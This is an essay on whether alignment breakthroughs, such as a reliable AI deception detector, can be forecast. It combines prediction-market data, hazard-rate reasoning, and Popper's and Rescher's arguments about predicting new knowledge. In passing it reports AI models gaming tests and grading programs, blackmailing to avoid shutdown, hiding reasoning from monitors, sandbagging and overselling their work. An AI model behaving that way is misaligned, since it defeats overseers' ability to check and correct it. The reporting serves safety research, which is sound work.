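# Can the arrival of alignment breakthroughs be forecast?

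## What a forecast of an alignment breakthrough would have to say

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers and users intend. It is needed because engineers train large language models rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. They first train a neural network to predict enormous amounts of text, then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards the attempts that pass. This procedure can reward behaviour the engineers didn't want. For example, a model that should write a working program may instead write one that only returns the right answers to the few tests it will face, and both programs earn the same score. *The Deception Problem* (2026) describes how researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, produced this kind of cheating in an experimental coding environment.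 A programmer who reads the code of a small program will spot the cheat, but once a model does weeks of research on its own, nobody may be able to read everything it does.

People want dates because a method for aligning very capable systems has to be ready before those systems are. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. He thinks that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Two months later, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Madison Mills (2026) reported that many staff at both companies no longer believed that anyone could safely release their strongest internal models. Some of Mills' sources thought the problem could be fixed,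 and others wanted training to stop. An estimate of when a fix might arrive is directly relevant to that disagreement, because a two-year slowdown looks sensible if the missing result is about two years away but much less so if it is twenty.

A breakthrough is a result that removes an obstacle to a field's further progress. Most good papers don't do this, but a reliable test for deception in a model would. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's Deception Team, 2026) explains that developers judge a model's alignment by running evaluations on it, and a model that deceives its evaluators will pass. Developers then discover the failure only after the model is in use. With a dependable lie detector, they could catch the failure during testing, change the training and test again, which is how the rest of machine learning makes progress.

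### Four things a forecast can state

A forecast about the deception test could state what researchers will find, whether they will find it, when, and who will find it. People often treat these four claims as one.

A forecast of content describes the discovery itself. The Deception Team at FAR.AI come close to one when they bet on white-box methods, which read a network's internal activity, over black-box monitoring, in which a second model reads the first one's output. They reason that a model that keeps up a consistent lie probably has to represent the truth somewhere in its computations, and that a probe (a small classifier that takes the internal activity as its input) could detect it. This gives others a place to look, but a complete forecast would also explain how to train the probe so that it keeps working on new kinds of lie. Anyone able to write that down would already have made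 the discovery, which is roughly Karl Popper's argument that no one can predict the growth of knowledge. Some people forecast content only by ruling approaches out. Michael Dickens, commenting on *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (2026), expects that no current approach will work and that whatever does work will be "something completely different".

Researchers may never manage to build such a test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe something, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. Calling a model's output strategically deceptive is like the first explanation, a stronger claim about beliefs and goals. The three Google DeepMind researchers think that the facts may not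 settle such claims for current language models, in which case even a perfect detector would have nothing definite to detect.

A forecast of timing is a probability that a described result will arrive by a given date. Traders on Manifold, a prediction site that runs mostly on play money, put 48% on Manifold's *AI honesty #3*, a question about whether interpretability tools for detecting deception will exist by 2027. (Interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings.)

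Forecasts can also name the discoverer. *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* (NMorrison, 2023) is a question on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' probability estimates. It concerns the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, and has a deadline of 30 June 2027. By June 2026, forecasters put the chance of such an announcement at 1%. That figure combines uncertainty about whether the problem will be solved, who will solve it, when, and whether OpenAI would announce it. If a rival company solved the whole problem before the deadline and OpenAI announced nothing, the answer would still be no.

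Someone can know a lot about one of these and nothing about the others. A 2022 estimate that alignment would be solved around 2037 gives a date but no description of the solution. The FAR.AI team's bet on white-box methods partly describes a solution, without predicting when it would arrive.

### How much of alignment is already solved

Forecasting when alignment as a whole will be solved requires knowing how much work is left, and specialists disagree about that. Transformer's 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* describes two people who had become less worried. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit a safety job, seeing "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8%, down from 40–50%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

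In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso argues that models learn what people regard as good and bad from their training text, and that later training pushes them towards the good fairly easily. Prompts alone rarely make them dishonest. When two other researchers trained a model against a lie-detecting probe, its rate of lying fell from 25% to 5% without any updates to the probe. Garriga-Alonso also finds that the reasoning models write out before they answer is mostly honest and contains no plotting. Garriga-Alonso concludes that developers can use each aligned model to help supervise a slightly stronger successor, and that today's tools "will probably suffice".

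*Alignment is not solved* (Jan Leike, 2026) describes an Anthropic test in which one AI agent tries to lure a model into misbehaving and another model grades the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between May and November 2025, and agentic misalignment, such as blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, fell to essentially zero. Leike, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, still calls the hard problem unsolved. All of this work relied on people being able to read and understand what the models produced. When people can no longer do that, they will be trying to raise a score that they cannot inspect and do not fully trust. Leike's team spent much of 2025 on tasks whose answers are hard to grade and made little progress.

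Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) explains why a good record so far settles little. As long as a person can read a transcript and see what went wrong, researchers have ground truth, and they can correct the model and try again. They lose that when the system is smarter than they are. The misaligned behaviour that researchers had caught by late 2025 was the easy sort, in which the model spelled out its bad reasoning in plain text. People catch what is easy to catch, and fixing it is no evidence about what they missed. Hubinger, also at Anthropic, borrows a scale of difficulty from a colleague, Chris Olah, on which alignment might be as hard as the steam engine, the Apollo programme or P versus NP, one of the deepest problems in computer science. Hubinger thinks the evidence has not ruled out Apollo-level difficulty. This makes forecasting hard, because the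 three levels imply very different dates.

The disagreement is mostly about the step from today's models to much stronger ones. Garriga-Alonso expects progress smooth enough for people to fail, learn and recover. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond people. Events later in 2026 were evidence against Garriga-Alonso's view. Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Mills' sources speak of internal models that hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the monitors, whereas legible, honest reasoning was one of the main premises of Garriga-Alonso's argument. Leike's remark in January that models "aren't really superhuman yet" is also out of date, since an Anthropic mathematician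 has now proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude. People can at least check a proof, unlike much of what Leike and Hubinger worry about.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that even current systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a middle view, that models get better aligned as they get more capable, but too slowly for the rising stakes. On that view, the standard for "solved" rises with every new model.

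"Alignment is solved" is a bad thing to forecast because two people could judge it differently on the same day, even if they agreed about every existing model. In a profile for the MATS research programme, Garriga-Alonso calls alignment solved for models in the current paradigm. Hubinger agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned but calls the problem unsolved. *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* goes further and likens the hope for a solution to the hope that one paper will deliver geopolitical stability.

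Forecasting sites deal with this by asking about substitutes, such as company statements and expert opinion. In September 2025, Manifold traders gave a 21% chance that OpenAI would state before 2030 that it already had the techniques to align a superintelligence safely, but a confident company could say so and be wrong. In Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029* (2025), forecasters estimate the share of experts who will consider the techniques of the day sufficient. Their median was 30.6% in July 2025, 40.6% in September 2025 and 19.8% in June 2026. Only 30 to 40 people had contributed, so a few newcomers can shift the median, and the swings are hard to read as news about alignment.

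### Milestones with written rules

A research milestone is a result described in advance precisely enough that people can agree whether anyone has reached it. In a forecast, that description is called the resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. Manifold's deception question lacked precise criteria, and its creator admitted to having no clear definition of "deceptive". One user declined to trade until the terms were clearer. When another asked whether the tools had to be reliable, the creator replied that a tool with almost no false alarms that caught 30% of deceptions would count and one that caught 1% would not, which left traders to guess about everything in between.

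Recent experiments allow a more precise forecast. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four lie detectors at the UK's AI Security Institute. They first prompted 31 openly available models to lie about facts the models knew. Then they trained 13 models to keep a secret, for instance to do badly on maths questions in English and deny it when asked. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors that don't use a model's written reasoning had medians of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to keep secrets.

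A usable milestone would then be that, by the end of 2028, a detector that does not read the written reasoning scores at least 0.9 on those 13 models and an outside team reproduces the result. Garriga-Alonso and Hubinger could both bet on that without agreeing about superintelligence. The outside team matters because a bug can make a forecast appear to have come true. An earlier group reported a probe that caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, which would have met a 90% threshold. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a fault in the released code, and the figure dropped to 73.2%.

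Making the forecast precise makes it less relevant. To be sure that a model was lying, the researchers needed proof that it believed otherwise, which they took from its written reasoning. Their test set therefore contains only lies that someone could already detect by other means, while the more worrying lies leave no such trace. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors become one useful auditing tool among several, from a strong hope, that they justify confident claims about what a model believes, such as a probability of at least 95% that it "does not believe it has goal G". A detector could pass the 0.9 mark without bringing researchers any closer to the strong hope. Contests have the same limitation. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* describes one team's four weeks of competing against 18 others to beat the best existing lie detectors. Such a contest produces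 a ranking on schedule, even if the field is still far from catching a model that is really scheming. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has the trustworthy examples of strategic deception that a more relevant test would need.

### Base rates, hazard rates and calibration

Once a milestone is clear, a forecaster can start from a base rate, which is how often comparable events have happened in the past. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone finds 20 comparable measurement problems in machine learning. Researchers solved 12 of them, and the 20 were open for a combined 120 years. That is one solution for every ten years a problem was open. The hard part is deciding which problems are comparable, since a different list gives a different rate.

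The same figures give a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Here it is 12/120, or 0.1 per year. If the hazard rate h stays constant, every short stretch of time multiplies the chance of still having no result by the same factor, and after t years that chance is e^(−ht). Hence

P(by time t) = 1 − e^(−ht)

With h = 0.1, the chance of a result within five years is 1 − e^(−0.5), about 39%, and within ten years about 63%. Adding up 10% for each year would overstate these chances as 50% and 100%.

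The formula makes two assumptions that may well be false for alignment. The first is that the result is certain to come eventually. If there is a 30% chance that no reliable deception test is possible, the five-year figure drops to 0.7 × 39%, or about 28%. The second is that the hazard rate stays fixed, although effort and tools change. If h is 0.1 for two years and then 0.3 for three, perhaps because AI agents take over much of the work, the exponent becomes 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, and the five-year chance rises from 39% to 67%. Much of the disagreement about dates comes from disagreement about whether the result is possible and how the hazard rate will change.

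A forecaster is well calibrated if about 40% of the events they give a 40% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Manifold describes its forecasts as within 4 percentage points of the true probability on average, but that record covers elections, sport and much else, most of it easier to judge than deception in a neural network. Someone who knows very little can also be well calibrated by always quoting the correct base rate, but they will never identify which problem is about to be solved. A single event cannot test calibration. If a working deception test appears in 2029, forecasters who gave it 39% and 67% can both claim to have been reasonable, and only a long run of smaller milestones would show which of them was better calibrated.

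## Popper's argument that the growth of knowledge cannot be predicted

Karl Popper (1902–1994), a philosopher of science from Vienna, is best known for the idea that a scientific theory has to forbid something, so that an observation could prove it false. He also attacked what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws that social scientists can use to predict the future. One of his main targets was Karl Marx, who held that feudalism must give way to capitalism, then socialism, then communism, without skipping a stage. Popper's claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge was a premise in this attack. He wasn't writing about research planning, so applying the claim to a forecast about, say, a reliable test for deception in an AI model takes some care.

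### The five steps of 1957

The main text of *The Poverty of Historicism*, which Popper first published as articles in the 1940s, treats historicism only as a poor method. By the time the book came out in 1957, Popper thought he had a refutation. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the preface in which he set it out, in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
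2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that works the way theoretical physics does.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the first three steps with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the resources and population growth of his day. Malthus couldn't know what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births. Marx had a different problem, because publishing his account of capitalism's faults gave capitalists the chance to repair them.

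New knowledge upset both forecasts, one about food and the other about revolution. A forecast of a breakthrough is about the new knowledge itself, so the relevant step in Popper's argument is his claim that no method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.

Popper qualified the argument as soon as he had stated it. He said economists can still test a theory by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, and he ruled out historical predictions only so far as the growth of knowledge might affect the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he考 thought most scientific predictions are conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen." Astronomers can drop the "if" and announce an eclipse because they combine conditional laws with the knowledge that the conditions hold. They can do this far ahead only because the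 solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. A research field is not, because new tools, money and people keep arriving from outside and each discovery can be made for the first time only once.

Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A trend such as technical progress is a fact about one stretch of history, and it lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. Base rates are trends, so a forecaster who applies one to a deception test assumes that conditions will stay similar. Popper accepted that trends are useful to know, but he objected to treating them as laws. A forecaster who only states a probability isn't treating a trend as a law.

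His concession about conditional predictions is less helpful. Popper would not object if a laboratory predicted that hiring 50 researchers would raise its salary bill. But predicting that those researchers would then find a dependable lie detector is predicting new knowledge, even though the prediction is conditional.

Brett Hall and Vaden Masrani, both admirers of Popper, disagreed about how far his argument extends. Hall had written on Twitter that all predictions involving people are prophecies, a word that Popper's followers use for worthless predictions. Masrani replied in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* that Popper's conclusion covers only the course of human history. The economist Javier Milei, then about to become president of Argentina, had forecast that after currency controls ended, inflation would be about 150% under one set of conditions and 450% under another. Masrani accepts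 this kind of forecast because people can check whether the conditions held and whether the inflation followed. He counts Milei's undated prediction of a technological singularity as a prophecy. Masrani also points out that Popper himself recommended small policy changes whose results people can compare with what they expected, which requires them to have expectations.

Masrani is right about economic policy, but the distinction is less useful for discoveries. A date makes a forecast checkable, which Popper valued, but "Researchers will find a dependable lie detector by 2028" is still a claim about new knowledge. Anyone defending it has to challenge Popper's premise directly.

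Masrani also argues by contradiction that some predictions about people must succeed, because if all of them were bound to be wrong, anyone could reverse theirs and be right. The argument is valid but shows very little, since someone who guesses coin tosses is right half the time and can't predict them at all. As a small test, Masrani predicted in the post that Hall would either rebut the argument or publicly change his mind. Hall's reply went online four hours later, but according to Masrani, Hall had written it in advance, so it is hard to say whether it was a rebuttal.

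### Having tomorrow's discovery today

Popper gave two arguments for the premise that the growth of knowledge can't be predicted. The shorter one is that if knowledge grows, people can't know today what they will only learn tomorrow. Popper called this argument convincing in itself but admitted that it wasn't a logical proof.

Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates Popper's argument with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Stone Age, one person predicts to another that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The forecaster struggles to describe a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because it has just been invented. MacIntyre concludes that no one can predict a radically new concept, since the prediction would have to contain the concept.

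Suppose the forecaster had instead said, "Within ten years, someone will find a way for two people to move a stone that now takes twenty." This prediction has a date and anyone can check it, but it doesn't contain the concept of a wheel. The forecaster might have good grounds for it, perhaps because several groups are working on the problem and have already got the number down to twelve. MacIntyre's story shows only that a full description of a new idea can't come before the idea. It gives no reason to doubt that someone can predict whether and when a discovery will happen, or estimate its probability.

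Even when people can fully describe a breakthrough, most of the work often remains. Mathematicians could state Fermat's Last Theorem for more than three centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. David Gordon mentions the television example in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* as the usual reply to Popper, but prefers a more direct objection.

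Gordon thinks that the short version is true only by definition. Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean things that people will know later and don't know now, so nobody can know any of it now. Gordon compares this with a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because they can't know the answers they don't know. That reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any answers they don't know. Similarly, Popper hasn't shown by logic that the future holds discoveries that nobody foresees. Gordon would happily bet that it does, based on past experience. But that makes the claim an empirical one, and how much of the future is foreseeable may differ between fields.

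This objection succeeds against Popper's claim to have refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons". It is weaker against his statement that we cannot know today what we will learn only tomorrow, because that statement is conditional on knowledge growing. Gordon also argues that we can know some things about the future even if we cannot know everything important about it, and this point matters more for forecasters.

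The short version also treats knowledge as all or nothing, but people can hold the right idea for years as a guess. Popper in particular should have allowed for this, since he thought science advances through bold conjectures that scientists test afterwards. The FAR.AI team that favours reading a model's internal activity over monitoring its output has a conjecture about the content of a future discovery. If it turns out to be correct, the team will have predicted part of the discovery before knowing that the conjecture was true.

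The philosopher Veli Virmajoki reports how philosophers answer this in *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom*, before criticising the wider view. If a theory implies a surprising result that scientists don't already believe, they can't have enough justification for the theory, so they aren't entitled to predict the result. Once they observe the result, they may come to believe the theory, but by then it's too late to predict the result.

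The discovery of Neptune counts against Popper's argument. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier noticed that Uranus strayed from the orbit predicted by Newton's mechanics. They independently calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause the deviation, and an astronomer in Berlin found one there. Both men had good grounds for forecasting a specific discovery, because the theory they used had already passed many tests. But the same method later failed when Le Verrier explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit. Such forecasts therefore deserve a probability between zero and one, and a higher one when a well-tested theory supports them. Alignment has no theory comparable to Newton's, so forecasts of what its researchers will discover are weaker.

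### Questions that nobody can ask yet

In *The problem of future knowledge*, Nicholas Rescher (2012) extends the argument to questions as well as answers. He holds that scientists often create the concepts they need in the course of making a discovery. Ancient scholars, for example, couldn't have understood the half-life of californium even if someone had told them. Rescher adds that most of the questions scientists now work on could not have come up a generation ago, so we can't list the questions of the future, let alone answer them.

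Yet Rescher sees "no inherent problem about predicting that a certain discovery will be made", though he thinks its nature can't be predicted. He describes a trade-off between detail and security. Someone who estimates that a tree is 25 feet high can be fairly sure that it is within 5 feet of that, surer that it is within 10, and completely sure that it is between an inch and 100 yards high. The same trade-off applies to forecasts about lie detectors. It's nearly certain that somebody will publish an improved one by the end of 2028, much less certain that one will score 0.9 on a particular set of secret-keeping models, and very unlikely that anyone can now name the training method that will do it.

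The argument so far limits only predictions of what will be discovered, but another of Rescher's comparisons also applies to when. Geologists can estimate how much gold or oil is left to find because they know the size of the earth, but nobody can estimate how much knowledge is left to find in that way. This makes it hard to date "solving alignment" by listing the remaining obstacles and estimating how long each will take, because some obstacles may involve concepts that don't exist yet. A forecaster can still give a meaningful date, but has to allow for delays from obstacles nobody has identified, with little basis for deciding how much time to add.

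A milestone with written rules avoids part of this problem because the question has already been stated, but the question can still go out of date. Researchers might find that "believing" and "deceiving" are poor categories for what happens in a neural network, much as chemists abandoned phlogiston, the substance that burning materials supposedly gave off. A milestone that requires a test for deception might then never be met because nobody wanted such a test any more, and a forecaster who had bet on it would lose even though the field had made great progress.

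Rescher also claims that the most important innovations are the least predictable, which would make breakthroughs especially hard to forecast. His best example is Louis Pasteur, who accidentally gave some chickens a weak culture of cholera. They fell ill but recovered, and stayed healthy when Pasteur later gave them a culture strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken. This led to an important line of research that nobody had planned. But Rescher counts unpredictability as part of what makes an innovation important, so his claim is partly true by definition. A breakthrough can also remove an obstacle that people have known about for decades.

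Virmajoki replies that all these arguments assume science will change radically. If present theories were secure, we could use them to judge future science without risk. Nobody knows how much science will change, so Virmajoki proposes working out several scenarios, each based on a different assumption. Virmajoki also denies that exact results are the only thing worth knowing about future science. For example, governments can't predict whether fusion power will ever be commercially useful, but they pay for large fusion experiments because these have a good chance of settling the question.

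The fusion case is a useful model for alignment. A laboratory can forecast with fair confidence that training models to keep secrets and then running detectors on them will show whether the detectors work, whatever the answer is. But Virmajoki's essay supports forecasters less than its title suggests. It quotes with approval a warning that predictions of particular future events are bound to fail, because such events depend on accidents and individual choices. Scenarios can prepare people for several possible futures, but someone deciding whether to delay a powerful model by two years also needs to know how likely each one is.

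### A machine that tries to predict itself

Popper's second supporting argument is more technical. He published it in 1950, in a two-part paper on indeterminism in physics, and developed it in *The Open Universe*, which he had largely written by 1962 but didn't publish until 1982. In the 1957 preface, he summarises the result as showing that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

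Popper was responding to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that knew every law of physics and the position and velocity of every particle, and could therefore calculate the entire future. According to Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Popper's version of this intelligence also knows all the physical laws and can carry out any calculation, but it is a physical object and part of the system it wants to predict.

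If someone asks such a machine at noon what it will print at one o'clock, it first needs a complete description of its own state. Storing that description changes the machine, so the description is now out of date. A corrected description has to include the stored one as well, and storing the corrected version changes the machine again.

Suppose an engineer solves this problem. The machine must still work out everything it will do between noon and one o'clock, including the calculation it is now performing. If it can find the result of a calculation only by going through all the steps, it will reach the answer at one o'clock or later, which is too late for a prediction.

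This condition matters because a machine that prints 7 whatever anyone asks has a shortcut and can predict its own output. Popper tried to close this gap with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, according to which a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A footnote in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) reconstructs his attempt. Someone asks the machine whether, at a later time, it will be able to settle the consistency of the information it then has. That later question is undecidable, so the machine can't predict what it will do with it. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a machine that answers every mathematical question with an error message. The machine would correctly predict that message, which would remove the difficulty. They find Popper's arguments interesting but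 not fully convincing.

They prefer a simpler argument, in which the predictor has unlimited information and computing power. The predictor must write down 0 or 1 as its forecast of a second system's choice. The second system sees the forecast and always chooses the opposite. If P is the prediction and A the action, a correct forecast requires P = A, but the second system guarantees A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution. The second system can be a few lines of code, so the argument doesn't depend on free will or human stubbornness.

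Takács describes a supercomputer that has to press a blue or a red button at 11:59 to predict which of two bulbs will light at noon. A small circuit detects which button was pressed and lights the other bulb, so the prediction is wrong even if the computer knows every detail of the circuit. Takács argues that the underlying problem is self-prediction, because once the forecast influences the circuit, the computer can't predict the circuit without predicting its own forecast. Following the philosopher Victor Gijsbers, Takács connects this with Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write a second program that checks whether it will itself stop and then does the opposite.

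Popper applied his result to societies. Scientists who read one another's papers influence one another, so together they form one large predictor, which can't calculate its own future results. This is reasonable as a claim about the complete future state of a society's knowledge, but it doesn't rule out one member predicting some of what another will find. For example, a supervisor who has already run an experiment in private can predict what a student will get when repeating it.

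The technical version is stronger than the short one because it applies to whether and when something happens, as well as to its content. The supercomputer can't predict whether the blue bulb will light at noon, even if it has a complete description of the bulb. Stating a probability doesn't help either. An engineer could build the circuit to light the blue bulb whenever the computer gives blue less than a 50% chance, and the red one otherwise, so the computer would never give the bulb that lights more than a 50% chance.

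But the result depends on a system that takes the forecast as input and acts against it, and discoveries don't generally behave like that. Traders' odds on Manifold don't change whether a probe trained on one kind of lie also catches another kind. People can respond to a forecast, for example by moving money towards a problem that looks nearly solved or by leaving it to others. Popper called such influences the Oedipus effect. Masrani compares them with a tyre gauge, which changes the pressure it measures by letting out a little air. Mechanics still use gauges because the change is small enough to ignore or correct for. A forecast that affects funding may shift the date of a discovery by months or years, which is a reason for wider error bars.

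Popper's argument about time doesn't rule out rough forecasts either, because it concerns a machine that has to deduce its exact future state. A computer that is copying files can estimate the remaining time without simulating itself, by dividing the amount left by the recent speed. These estimates are often bad, but they are better than nothing, and they don't contradict Gödel. Forecasters who use base rates do something similar for research, but they don't know how much work is left.

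A less ambitious part of Popper's case, his point about precision, is a stronger objection to forecasts that name a date. The biologist John Maynard Smith singles it out in his London Review of Books review of *The Open Universe*. To predict the future to a given accuracy, one would have to know how accurately to measure the present, and often there is no answer, because a tiny difference at the start can grow into a huge one. Mathematicians now call this chaos. McDonough explains the same outlook with Popper's contrast between clocks and clouds, in which Popper thought the world was mostly cloud. McDonough infers that an economist may be able to predict the effect of a stimulus over a few years, but not over fifty.

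This is an empirical point about how quickly forecasts get worse, and it applies directly to timing and probability. If Pasteur's culture had been a bit stronger, the chickens would have died and someone else might have found the effect years later. Forecasters should therefore spread their probability over a wide range of dates, especially for distant results. They can still make useful forecasts, just as anyone can look up how often it rains in London in July without being able to say whether it will rain there on a particular day next July. Historians have also catalogued many cases in which independent groups made the same discovery at about the same time, which would be rare if accidents decided everything.

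### Atomic power and the first Earth-like planet

One of Rescher's examples of a bad science forecast comes from Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics. Responding to speculation about atomic bombs, Millikan called it "highly improbable" that there was any appreciable amount of subatomic energy to tap. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting of the British Association in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine".

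Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. By his later account, the remark irritated him and started him thinking about how Rutherford might be wrong, and he found the answer while walking through the city. A neutron has no electric charge, so an atomic nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, those two would release four, and after 80 rounds there would be more than 10²⁴ neutrons. Each round would also release energy.

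Rutherford's forecast of occurrence failed nine years later, when a reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942. He had some grounds for the forecast, since the experiments of the time used far more energy to accelerate particles than they got back, but he missed a process that nobody had yet described. Popper's argument would lead us to expect this kind of mistake, at least as much from people who say "never" as from people who give a date. It therefore also applies to the claim that no current approach to alignment will work, which is a forecast about future knowledge.

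Szilard's case fits MacIntyre's wheel example less well. Szilard had the central concept in 1933 and applied for a patent in 1934, so by MacIntyre's reasoning there should have been nothing left to predict, but the discovery that made the concept workable was still five years away. Szilard had made a conditional prediction that a chain reaction is possible if an element gives off more neutrons than it absorbs. He didn't know whether any element met that condition.

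Szilard understood the idea better than anyone and already had much of its content, but this barely helped him predict when the missing piece would be found. In December 1938, after years of work on the wrong elements, he had more or less given up, and he suggested that the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, withdraw it. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nucleus had split, and early in 1939 Szilard and others confirmed that the splitting released extra neutrons.

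This story doesn't provide a base rate for expert error. People retell it because a great expert was wrong almost at once, and they don't retell the many correct dismissals of perpetual-motion machines. It does show that predicting what will be discovered and predicting when can be separate problems in practice.

In 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Gregory Laughlin predicted when a discovery would be made without saying how or where. Their paper, *A Scientometric Prediction of the Discovery of the First Potentially Habitable Planet with a Mass Similar to Earth*, gave each known planet outside the solar system a habitability score between 0 and 1, based on its mass and estimated temperature. The best scores had been rising as telescopes improved. Arbesman and Laughlin extrapolated that rise to the date when a planet would score like Earth, and repeated the calculation on many random resamples of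 the list to get a spread of dates. They predicted an announcement in the first half of 2011, most likely in early May, but the spread was much wider than that, with about a 75% chance of discovery by 2020.

May 2011 passed without a discovery that astronomers now accept as the first potentially habitable planet similar to Earth. In September 2010, another team had announced Gliese 581g, a planet with at least three times Earth's mass that orbited in its star's habitable zone, the range of distances at which liquid water could exist. Other astronomers couldn't confirm it, and a 2014 analysis attributed the signal to activity on the star. Also in 2014, astronomers announced Kepler-186f, which is close to Earth's size and orbits in the habitable zone, but they couldn't measure its mass. Proxima Centauri b, announced in 2016, has a minimum mass about 1.3 times Earth's and is also in the habitable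 zone, though nobody knows whether it is habitable. The forecast was therefore about three years early if a similar size is enough, or about five if the planet must have a measured mass.

The most likely date was wrong, though the wider distribution looks reasonable. A single case can't show whether the method was well calibrated, but it does show that there is no contradiction in predicting the date of a discovery that one can't describe in detail. Arbesman and Laughlin didn't need to know which star the planet would orbit, and nothing in Popper's short argument implies that they did.

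They also had an advantage that alignment researchers mostly lack. Planets are more like Rescher's gold than his unknown concepts, because astronomers knew what they were looking for, expected it to exist and could measure how close each find came to it. Forecasters can similarly extrapolate the balanced accuracy of lie detectors, but only for one narrow milestone. Nobody has a scale for alignment as a whole on which today's methods score, say, 0.6 and a solution scores 1.

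## Catalogues of discoveries made more than once

Around 1611, four astronomers in different parts of Europe independently discovered sunspots. Sociologists of science call such a discovery a multiple, and they call a discovery made by only one person or group a singleton. Multiples interest forecasters because they are evidence against the idea that discoveries are accidents. If four people find the same thing in the same year, something probably made it easy to find that year, and anyone who knew about that cause might have predicted the date. For sunspots, the cause was the telescope, which had appeared in the Netherlands in 1608.

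### How the lists grew

In 1922, two American social scientists, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, listed 148 discoveries made more than once, which they had found mostly in histories of science. Some are famous, such as calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Ogburn and Thomas knew that two people seldom discover exactly the same thing. They counted the hypothesis that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, although Laplace had worked it out in more detail than Kant, but left out the circulation of the blood because Cesalpino and Harvey had contributed such different things. They also included a principle of hydrostatics that Archimedes and Simon Stevin found about eighteen centuries apart. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a brief summary of their article, they concluded that inventions are inevitable if the preconditions are in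 place, but unknowable in advance.

The sociologist Robert Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber later examined 264 multiples from the years 1600 to 1950. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that the largest collection to date, with 1,434 multiples, took the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton a decade to compile by hand.

These lists prove that multiples happen but don't show how common they are, because the compilers looked only for multiples and didn't count the discoveries that somebody made alone.

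### Merton's claim about singletons

Ogburn thought that a list of inventions made only once would prove little. Once an invention is widely known, nobody has any reason to invent it again, so the lack of a second inventor doesn't show that nobody else could have invented it.

Merton went further and held that "all scientific discoveries are in principle 'multiples'", as quoted in Edge's *Kaleidoscopic Discovery Engine*. The historian John Hedley Brooke explains in the *London Review of Books* that Merton thought singletons were the exception and needed explaining. Merton explained most of them as forestalled multiples, in which one person published first and others who would have made the same discovery gave up or never started.

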